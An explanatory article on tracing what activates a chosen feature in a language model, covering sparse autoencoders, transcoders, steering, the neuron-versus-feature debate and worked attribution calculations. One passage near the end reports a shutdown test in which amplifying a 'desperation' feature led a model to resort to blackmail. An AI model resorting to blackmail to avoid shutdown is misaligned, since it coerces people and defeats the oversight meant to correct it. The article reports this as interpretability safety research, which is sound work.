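# Feature-steering visualisation: tracing what activates a chosen feature in a language model

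## Features, steering and the idea of tracing backwards

Feature-steering visualisation shows what activates a chosen feature inside a language model, an AI system that produces text one piece at a time. A feature is roughly a pattern of internal activity that goes with one recognisable kind of content. A researcher picks one feature, calculates backwards to find which earlier features and input words activated it, and draws the connections as a diagram. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's computation in terms people can follow.

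Researchers usually call this kind of tracing attribution, circuit tracing or feature circuits, rather than "feature-steering visualisation". "Emitter" is not a standard term either, and "target feature" is a clearer name for the feature at the start of the trace. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls its diagrams attribution graphs, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls its diagrams transcoder feature circuits. Most such diagrams start from the model's output, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a point inside the model and calls this Concept-Targeted Attribution. "Feature steering" already has another meaning, which is nearly the reverse of a backward trace. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the term for fixing a feature's activity at a chosen value while the model runs.

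### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer is a small neural network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to pick the next token. One complete run from input tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

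Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out in two steps:

- vector after attention = incoming vector + outputs of the attention heads
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + output of the MLP

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Each sublayer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the residual stream equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Backward tracing depends on this because the sum can be split into terms whose origins are known. "Upstream" means earlier in this computation than a given feature, and "downstream" means later.

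### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron is a poor unit for explaining a model because it often responds to many unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the hypotheses that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A feature is one of these directions, and its activation measures how strongly it is present at a given token.

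To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few active features. It holds two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines how active feature $i$ is on an activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is a constant and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction:

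$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total amount of feature activity, so most features stay at zero on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

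Steering a feature adds more of its decoder vector to the residual stream, while tracing its causes starts from its encoder vector, because that is the direction the feature reads. The encoder vector is harder to interpret. *Steering LLMs?* treats decoder vectors as the better representation of what a feature stands for, because an encoder vector is tuned to distinguish a signal from others and may not reflect that signal alone.

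An SAE describes the state of the residual stream at one point but doesn't explain the MLP computation between points. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder form, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so each feature represents a step in the computation. These features need not be harder to understand than an SAE's. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several later ones. They substitute it for the model's MLPs and calculate their graphs on the resulting replacement model.

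### Steering, and what it leaves out

The best-known example of steering dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A later edition of their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that the model began to describe itself as the bridge when they held the feature at ten times its highest observed activation. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would recommend paying the bridge toll to a user who asked how to spend $10, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

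The procedure is simple. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it for newcomers: run the model up to the chosen layer, pass the activations through the SAE's encoder, raise or lower one feature, decode the result, and put it back into the model in place of the original activations. The rest of the forward pass then proceeds from the altered vector. (Too large an increase spoils the text.)

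Steering shows what a feature does, but not what normally activates it. Suppose a researcher steers a feature at layer 20 on the fifth token. The earlier layers at that token have already run, and attention never carries information back to the first four tokens. Steering can therefore change only the later layers, at the fifth token and any tokens after it. Whatever would normally activate the feature is in the earlier computation, which steering doesn't change. In the Golden Gate experiments, the normal causes were absent because Templeton and colleagues steered the feature in contexts where it was inactive.

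Another feature became active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The paper notes that these observations show only that the feature responds to bugs, and that separate experiments are needed to show an effect on behaviour. In those experiments, holding the feature at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the feature was pushed strongly negative, the model responded to faulty code with the output it would have produced without the bug. Together, these results are good evidence of what kind of text activates the feature and what effect it has, but they don't identify the upstream features that detect the mismatch between one variable name and another.

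A backward trace is meant to supply that missing piece. The researcher runs the model on an ordinary prompt, without changing anything, and records the activations. The calculation starts from the target feature's encoder vector and assigns each upstream feature and each input token an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the target's value. For a direct connection, this is the upstream feature's activation times the strength of the connection. Dunefsky and colleagues then repeat the step for the largest contributors, and again for the largest contributors to those, discarding the minor ones each time. The resulting chains of contributions are the routes in an attribution graph. Only the attribution calculation works backwards, since the model itself runs forwards as usual.

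However, a trace of what activates a feature has to end at that feature, and computing backwards does not guarantee this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) constructs an attribution graph of how the effect of steering spreads through successive layers, and notes that either forward-mode or backward-mode differentiation can compute it. The graph runs from an injected vector to the model's decision about whether it detects one, so it shows the effects of steering whichever method is used.

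Researchers can use steering to test what causes a target feature to activate if they steer upstream features instead of the target itself. If suppressing an upstream feature lowers the target's activation, that is evidence of a causal link, and Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs this way. But the researcher still has to choose which of the many active upstream features to suppress, and the backward trace supplies the candidates.

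### When the steered words come back as input

All of this concerns a single forward pass, but a written answer takes many. After each pass, the model appends the token it has picked and runs again on the longer text. A steered model picks different tokens, which then enter at the first layer. Once it has written "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the early layers process words that would not otherwise have been there. Steering in the middle of the model therefore also changes activity in earlier layers on later passes.

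The loop's effect is visible in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), which reports that the steered model did not seem aware of its fixation until after it had repeatedly mentioned the bridge. To exclude such cases, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if the description depends on that state through internal computation, and not through words the model has already produced.

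A researcher cannot find a feature's causes by steering it, letting the model write for a while, and then reading the altered early layers. In the layers upstream of the intervention, activity changes only at positions after the original prompt, and those changes are results of the steering. The new words may well activate the feature in its ordinary way, as a mention of the bridge presumably would, but holding the feature at a fixed value masks any natural response. Even with the steering switched off, seeing the feature active on those words would not reveal which upstream features activated it. That would take a backward calculation on the new text, and the answer would apply to that text, not to the original prompt.

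Steered text can also give a completely wrong idea of which words activate a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in one of Google's Gemma 2 models that, when amplified, makes the model write about hair and, at higher strengths, repeat "hair" endlessly. The tokens that activate this feature most strongly include none of the tokens it most promotes, even though the output suggests that it responds to the word "hair".

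### Three questions to keep apart

- What activates the feature?
- What does the feature do?
- Why did the model give the answer it gave?

An example from Hanna and Ameisen involves all three. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family, continues with "an", and features for "accountant" are already active. The words about financial records presumably activate them. Across prompts of this type, the effect of such features depended on the intervention. Setting them to zero made the model less likely to produce "an" where "an" was correct, but steering on them often brought out the planned noun and seldom the article. These features are only part of the reason for "an", since only a modest share of the total influence from input to output passed through them. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest went through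 features that call for an article, whether "a" or "an".

What activates a feature often differs from what the feature does. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each an input score, for how well its strongest triggers matched the tokens its decoder vector points to, and an output score, for how much amplifying it raised the probability of those tokens. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, and few features scored high on both. A feature with low scores may still have a function, because both scores are based only on tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention between positions without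 matching any recognisable token on either the input or the output side.

The causes of a feature can also differ from the causes of the answer. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, which the model safely continues with "removed". Tracing back from that word explains the safe continuation but doesn't directly explain how the model represented the toxicity. They therefore traced from both the output and a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the model's activations, and then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two resulting graphs. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features specific to the probe's graph cut the average probe score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those specific to the output's graph changed the next token every time and barely moved the score. The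 separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the probe's graph changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

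## Choosing the feature to start from

A backward trace starts from a single number, the target's value at one token position in one prompt. The target can therefore be anything whose value a researcher can calculate as a single number from the model's activations. Targets are usually neurons, features from an SAE or transcoder, or the directions of linear probes.

### Neurons, learned features and probes

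A neuron is one hidden unit inside an MLP sublayer. It comes with the model, so nobody has to train an auxiliary network to get it. Many recent models use gated neurons, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the vector that each one adds to the residual stream $x$:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

The neuron reads two directions, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$, and writes one, $w_{out}$. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that lets small negative values through. The neuron's activation is the product of the first two factors, and $w_{out}$ corresponds to a feature's decoder vector. Unlike a feature's activation, a neuron's can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts $w_{out}$ from the residual stream. The positive and negative sides are called poles, and they can be associated with different content.

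A trace can start from an SAE or transcoder feature only if someone has trained a dictionary of features for that model and layer, and that dictionary contains a feature for the content of interest.

To use a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept, such as toxicity. They then collect texts with and without it and fit a direction that separates the model's activations on the two sets. The probe's score serves as the target, as in the toxicity traces by Palit and colleagues. This method avoids searching through a dictionary but needs labelled examples, and later layers may not use the direction it finds.

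### Finding candidates

A dictionary can hold millions of features, so most searches begin with labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, labels many of them with a short description, and researchers can search these descriptions for a word such as "deception". A language model usually writes the descriptions after reading the passages that activate each feature most.

To check a feature's label, a researcher goes back to the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which they find by running the model over a large body of text. Gerstner and Schütze collected such passages for every neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model, using about 20 million tokens. They kept a separate list for each of the four sign combinations of $w_{gate} \cdot x$ and $w_{in} \cdot x$.

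One neuron in the last layer shows why the separate lists were useful. Its output vector points towards the word "again". In about two thirds of cases, the gate value was positive and the other value was negative, and the strongest of these examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later", with no obvious link to "again". In about 17% of cases, both values were negative, and the strongest of these examples were places where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". A tool that kept only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern.

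The tokens that a feature directly promotes are a separate source of evidence. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits shows which tokens these are. This takes little compute and needs no text, but it covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. A feature in the middle of the model can also act through later layers.

A researcher who already has a prompt in mind can run the model on it and choose from the features that become active. This leaves far fewer candidates, because most features are inactive on any given token. It also guarantees that the chosen feature has a positive activation to explain on that prompt.

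A broad behaviour such as reasoning has no single prompt or word to search for, so researchers often compare two collections of text and pick the features whose activity differs most between them.

### Labels that follow the wording

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen by this kind of comparison. They were concerned that written-out reasoning also differs from other text in vocabulary, so a feature that detects "wait" or "let" would separate the two collections well without representing any reasoning.

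They also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose the activation vector on reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, standing for the many ways to phrase the same reasoning. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the SAE's penalty on feature activity. The cue is one large component and survives the penalty. The variation is many small components, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. The expected squared size of what remains of the variation is at most

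$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For a fixed penalty, this falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The model is deliberately simple, with a perfect dictionary and no training process. Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments, not to prove anything about real SAEs.

The experiments cover 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each feature, Ma and colleagues took the highest activation in each text, and then compared the averages for reasoning text (R) and ordinary web text (NR):

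$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R} - \bar{a}_i^{NR}}{s_{pooled}}$$

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features with the highest $d$ in each combination as candidates. They then found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried several methods, including placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting short phrases.

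Inserting a few words made between 45% and 90% of the candidate reasoning features significantly more active. That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and counts the best result from any insertion method for each feature. Large effects, with $d$ of at least 0.8, appeared in 23% to 66% of the candidates for the three main models.

In a harder test of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than a twentieth of that maximum. Of the 248 features tested, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as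 "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

The standard was strict because a feature had to stay stable under paraphrases written to stop it from activating. Gemini also made the final classification. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activity. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues in one feature.

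A trace from a mislabelled feature may still be accurate. If a feature labelled as reasoning actually responds to the phrase "Let's break down", the trace should lead back to those words, and the mistake is to present the diagram as an account of how the model reasons. The trace can reveal the wrong label when nearly all of the attribution goes to one stock phrase. A quick way to check the label before tracing is to insert that phrase into unrelated text and see whether the feature activates.

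### Look-alike features with different effects

A label can also be right about what activates a feature but misleading about the feature's effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of short research notes, includes an experiment by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner on features that look the same when described in the usual ways. The notes present their results as preliminary, like findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

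The example begins with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass in one word. Several features of a cross-layer transcoder become active on it, including two, Feature A and Feature B, that seem to mean "green". Both are active on the same token, in similar middle layers. The passages that activate them most strongly are similar pieces of code about the colour green, and the words they promote are all related to green. The model still answered "Green" when the researchers suppressed Feature A, but it answered "Red" when they suppressed Feature B.

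The difference became visible in the features further downstream. The researchers ranked these by TWERA, a measure that weights the connections between features by how they activate together on real text. Feature A led to features for colour codes, such as those that predict the next digits of a hexadecimal code. Feature B led to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

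If Feature A concerns green as a code, it should affect the answer when the question is about a code. When the researchers suppressed Feature A and asked the model for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Feature A therefore affects the answer about the hex code but not the answer about grass.

Three candidate features for a question about the colour of a sapphire all appeared to concern blue. Only one of them changed the answer when suppressed, from "blue" to "red", and its downstream features were about naming the colour. The researchers interpret another as a general colour feature. The third had downstream features for the red, green and blue channels of a screen. Its strongest examples had looked like text about blue, but on a second reading they concerned the three colours as a group. In this case, examining the downstream features corrected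 the description of both what activates the feature and what effect it has.

To see whether the pattern was more general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt and suppressing the others did not. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to rank the features by how likely each was to be the effective one, and varied the information it received. The score was the normalised rank of the correct feature:

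$$\frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and output words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| Examples, output words and downstream features | 0.355 |

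With examples alone, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. Output words barely helped, although they are the standard evidence for what a feature does. Downstream features helped more, but even with all the information, the correct feature in a group of four would rank just below second place on average. The researchers tested only ten groups and chose ones whose features were hard to tell apart, so the scores are weak evidence about features in general.

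Anthropic also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to "desperation", with similar examples and output words. Only one had downstream features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features about discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers amplified that one feature, but not when they amplified any of the others.

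Which feature to trace therefore depends on what you want to explain. On the grass prompt, a trace from Feature A can show which words and upstream features activated it, but not why the model answered "Green". Feature B is the better starting point for that. Suppressing each candidate on the prompt and checking whether the answer changes is more reliable than relying on any of the descriptions, and it takes only a few extra runs for a handful of candidates.

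### Detecting an input and driving an output

The green features illustrate the gap that Arad and colleagues measured between what activates a feature and what it does. Most descriptions cover only what activates a feature, yet researchers often choose one for its effect. Gerstner and Schütze describe the same division in research on neurons, where most studies look at the inputs that activate a neuron, some look at its output vector, and few compare the two.

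One such comparison measures the angle between a neuron's input direction, $w_{in}$, and its output direction, $w_{out}$. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two directions tend to be less similar in neurons whose gate value is positive more often. Knowing what a neuron responds to therefore isn't enough to tell what it adds.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone searching the descriptions for "John" would miss it, and someone looking only at its inputs might conclude that it mixes computer security with religion.

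In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both the passages that activate them and a readout of what they contribute. In their tests, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

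### The dispute over neurons and learned features

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are a sensible place to start. The case against them is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%. Results like this led many researchers to train SAEs instead.

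SAEs rest on an assumption of their own, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes as the view that a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of the model. Gerstner and Schütze cite recent studies in which SAEs did not always outperform simpler methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and use neurons to trace circuits from end to end.

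In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI startup, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for polysemanticity. One standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline they share.

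For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons branching out as they learn. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

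The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata notes that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 1.7% figure from 2023 measured how well a short explanation predicted a neuron's activity, so the increase is due partly to better tools and partly to asking a different question.

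A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The paper also traces which upstream neurons activated each neuron and which downstream neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

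Using written descriptions, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The test used random text as the comparison, so it doesn't show that a description can distinguish close cases such as the two green features. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their claim is strongest for high activations.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the larger claim. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times also reports a concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron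 for pointed objects could play a quite different role in combination with another neuron.

The choice of text also matters, because a description of a neuron or SAE feature drawn from ordinary text is least reliable in unexpected situations outside the training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one aim of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in such situations.

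Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated inputs but contributes the same name each time.

A target with several possible causes is not a serious problem for a backward trace, because each trace covers one prompt. For the question about the password tool, the routes to the "John" neuron should lead back to the words about passwords, not to the Gospels. The neurons further upstream in the diagram are harder to interpret, because each needs its own description and the reader has to know which of its roles applies.

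The number of neurons could also become a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has far more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which send every token through all of their neurons, though in one family it rose only 1.4-fold.

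These counts cover everything a model needs for its predictions, so a trace from one target should involve far fewer neurons. They also don't show whether each neuron has one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim in a separate labelling study.

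## How the backward signal is calculated

After a researcher picks a target feature and a prompt, the calculation splits the feature's value into contributions from everything upstream. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced the method for transcoder features, and Ameisen and colleagues extended it to cross-layer transcoders.

The dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream equals the sum of its dot products with the separate terms in the stream, so every upstream term has its own share of the result. If a source feature $s$ writes directly to the place where the target $t$ reads, its share is

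$$f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Each source's share is its activation times the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the target reads. The shares plus the target's constant bias $b_t$ add up to the target's pre-activation, which is its value before the ReLU.

Attention and normalisation complicate the calculation. Each attention head gives a weight to every position it reads, and these weights depend on the residual stream. Before each sublayer, the model also normalises the residual vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The usual remedy is to record the attention weights and divisors on the prompt and treat them as constants. Every direct connection between two features is then linear, so doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution. Because the attention weights are fixed, the trace can't show why a head attended to one token and not another.

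### The steps

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the active features at every token position, their activations, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors.
2. Freeze the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values. Block the backward signal at the MLPs, because the transcoder features take over their role and appear in the graph as separate nodes.
3. Place the target's encoder vector in the residual stream at the layer and position where the target reads.
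4. Propagate this vector backwards through the residual connections and attention heads to every earlier layer and position.
5. Wherever an active feature writes to the residual stream, take the dot product of the arriving signal and the feature's decoder vector, and multiply it by the feature's activation.

The signal starts as the encoder vector $e_t$ because that vector is the gradient of the pre-activation, $e_t \cdot x + b_t$, with respect to $x$. The gradient lists how fast the pre-activation changes as each coordinate of $x$ changes. Raising any coordinate of $x$ by one unit changes the pre-activation by the matching coordinate of $e_t$.

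In the general case, the source can be a cross-layer feature at an earlier token, and Ameisen and colleagues give its attribution as

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

- $f_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. An inactive feature has an attribution of zero.
- $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$. A cross-layer feature has one for each layer it writes to, and the sum adds up their effects between the source's layer $\ell_s$ and the target's layer $\ell_t$.
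- $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the coordinates of one vector change with those of another. Here it carries the signal from the target back to layer $\ell$ at the source's position, with attention, normalisation and the MLPs frozen.
- $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector.

The Jacobian is a sum over every path between the two places. At each layer, a path can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies the signal by the attention weight and the head's fixed matrix. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to an earlier token and copies that token's vector unchanged. A target encoder of (1, 2) then arrives at the earlier token as (0.5, 1). A feature there with activation 2 and decoder (0, 1) contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the target. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the vector arriving at the earlier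 token works like an encoder vector, so the same calculation can continue from there.

The same formula, without the activation factor, gives the attributions for token embeddings and error nodes. Error nodes represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Adding these errors back as constants makes every activation in the replacement model match the original on this one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen describe the direct effects as exact with these constants in place, conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation divisors.

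One backward pass finds every direct contribution to a single target. Building a full graph takes another pass for each feature in it, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### A worked example

This example has one token position and a residual stream with two coordinates, and it leaves out attention and normalisation. The target has encoder vector (1, 2) and bias −1. Feature A is in layer 1, and features B and C are in layer 2.

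| Source | Activation | Decoder vector | Vector added to the stream | Contribution to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | – | – | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| A | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| B | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| C | 4 | (1, −1) | (4, −4) | −4 |
| Layer-2 error | – | – | (0.2, −0.1) | 0 |

Each contribution is the dot product of the added vector with the target's input direction, (1, 2). For C, this is 4 × 1 + (−4) × 2 = −4, so C suppresses the target. The error is nonzero, but its dot product with (1, 2) is zero, so it contributes nothing.

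The contributions add up to 4.5, and the bias of −1 brings the target to 3.5. In the forward calculation, the added vectors sum to (7.7, −1.6), whose dot product with (1, 2) is also 4.5.

These are only the direct contributions. A also affects the target through B, which reads the stream after A has written to it. B's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), so A contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to B's activation of 2, and the token contributes the other 0.5. Each unit of B's activation adds 2 to the target, because B's decoder (0, 1) has a dot product of 2 with (1, 2). The route from A through B therefore contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the target, as much as A's direct connection.

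A has no effect on the target through C, because C's encoder vector, (0, 8), is zero in the first coordinate, the only one A writes to. C's activation of 4 comes entirely from the token. The token therefore adds 1.5 to the target directly and 1 through B, but subtracts 4 through C.

The contributions don't always predict what happens when a researcher removes a feature. B contributes 4, so removing it should take the target from 3.5 to −0.5. But the ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the target falls by only 3.5. Halving B's activation lowers the target by 2, as the attribution predicts, because the target stays above zero. Removing A also lowers the target by 3.5, although its two routes together contribute 6, so ablation would make A and B look equally important.

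### Following the routes further back

To find out what activated B, the researcher makes B the new target and repeats the calculation from its encoder vector. To follow one particular route, Dunefsky and colleagues scale the new signal by the connection they have just crossed. If the signal $p$ arrives at feature $i$, the signal that continues upstream is

$$p_{new} = (p \cdot d_i)\, e_i$$

In the worked example, the signal (1, 2) reaches B and continues as 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) with A's contribution to the stream, (3, 0), is 3, which is the value of the route from A through B.

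The number of routes grows quickly with depth, so Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. In each round, they extend the current routes by one step in every possible way and keep only the $N$ with the highest attributions. They then merge the routes into a graph, counting any shared part only once. A greedy search can miss a route whose first step is weak. The published procedure also ranks attributions by signed value, not magnitude, so a strong negative contributor such as C would be among the first discarded.

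Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, prune during the backward pass, stopping the signal at each weak node as soon as they reach it. The usual method deletes every node below some threshold after the pass, so the remaining nodes may keep credit for effects that went through deleted ones. If a researcher deleted B after the pass, A would keep its full 6 even though half of it went through B. Stopping the signal at B would leave A with 3. On 20 sentences in which GPT-2 Small had to supply the right name, pruning during the pass explained the model's output better than the usual method at each graph size tried.

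They also prove that, in such a graph, the attributions of the nodes with no inputs of their own add up to the target's value. In the worked example, if A has no bias, the token accounts for all of A's activation, and its total over every route is 1.5 + 1 − 4 + 6 = 4.5. The error adds 0 and the target's bias subtracts 1, which gives the target's value of 3.5. This check can be used to measure how much of the target's value a pruned graph covers, without running the model again. But it only tests the graph's arithmetic, so it can't show that the original model computes the target in the same way.

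Ge and colleagues used the method on features inside GPT-2 Small as well as on its output. They traced a feature that activates on tokens inside square brackets, using text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", and found that most of its activation came from an earlier feature for the opening bracket. The opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the traced feature's activation at a token "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The figures exceed 100% because other contributions were negative. The main negative contribution came from a feature for the closing bracket, which explains the large figure at "3", just after the inner bracket closes. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through a single attention head.

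A second trace used a sentence containing "WebM" twice. It started from a feature that was active on the second "Web" and promoted "M" as the next token. A feature at the first "M" contributed the most, at 35% of the activation. Seven related features, including some for the letter "M" and some for single capital letters in general, supplied another 33%. Most of this came through one attention head, which copied information from the first "WebM" to the second.

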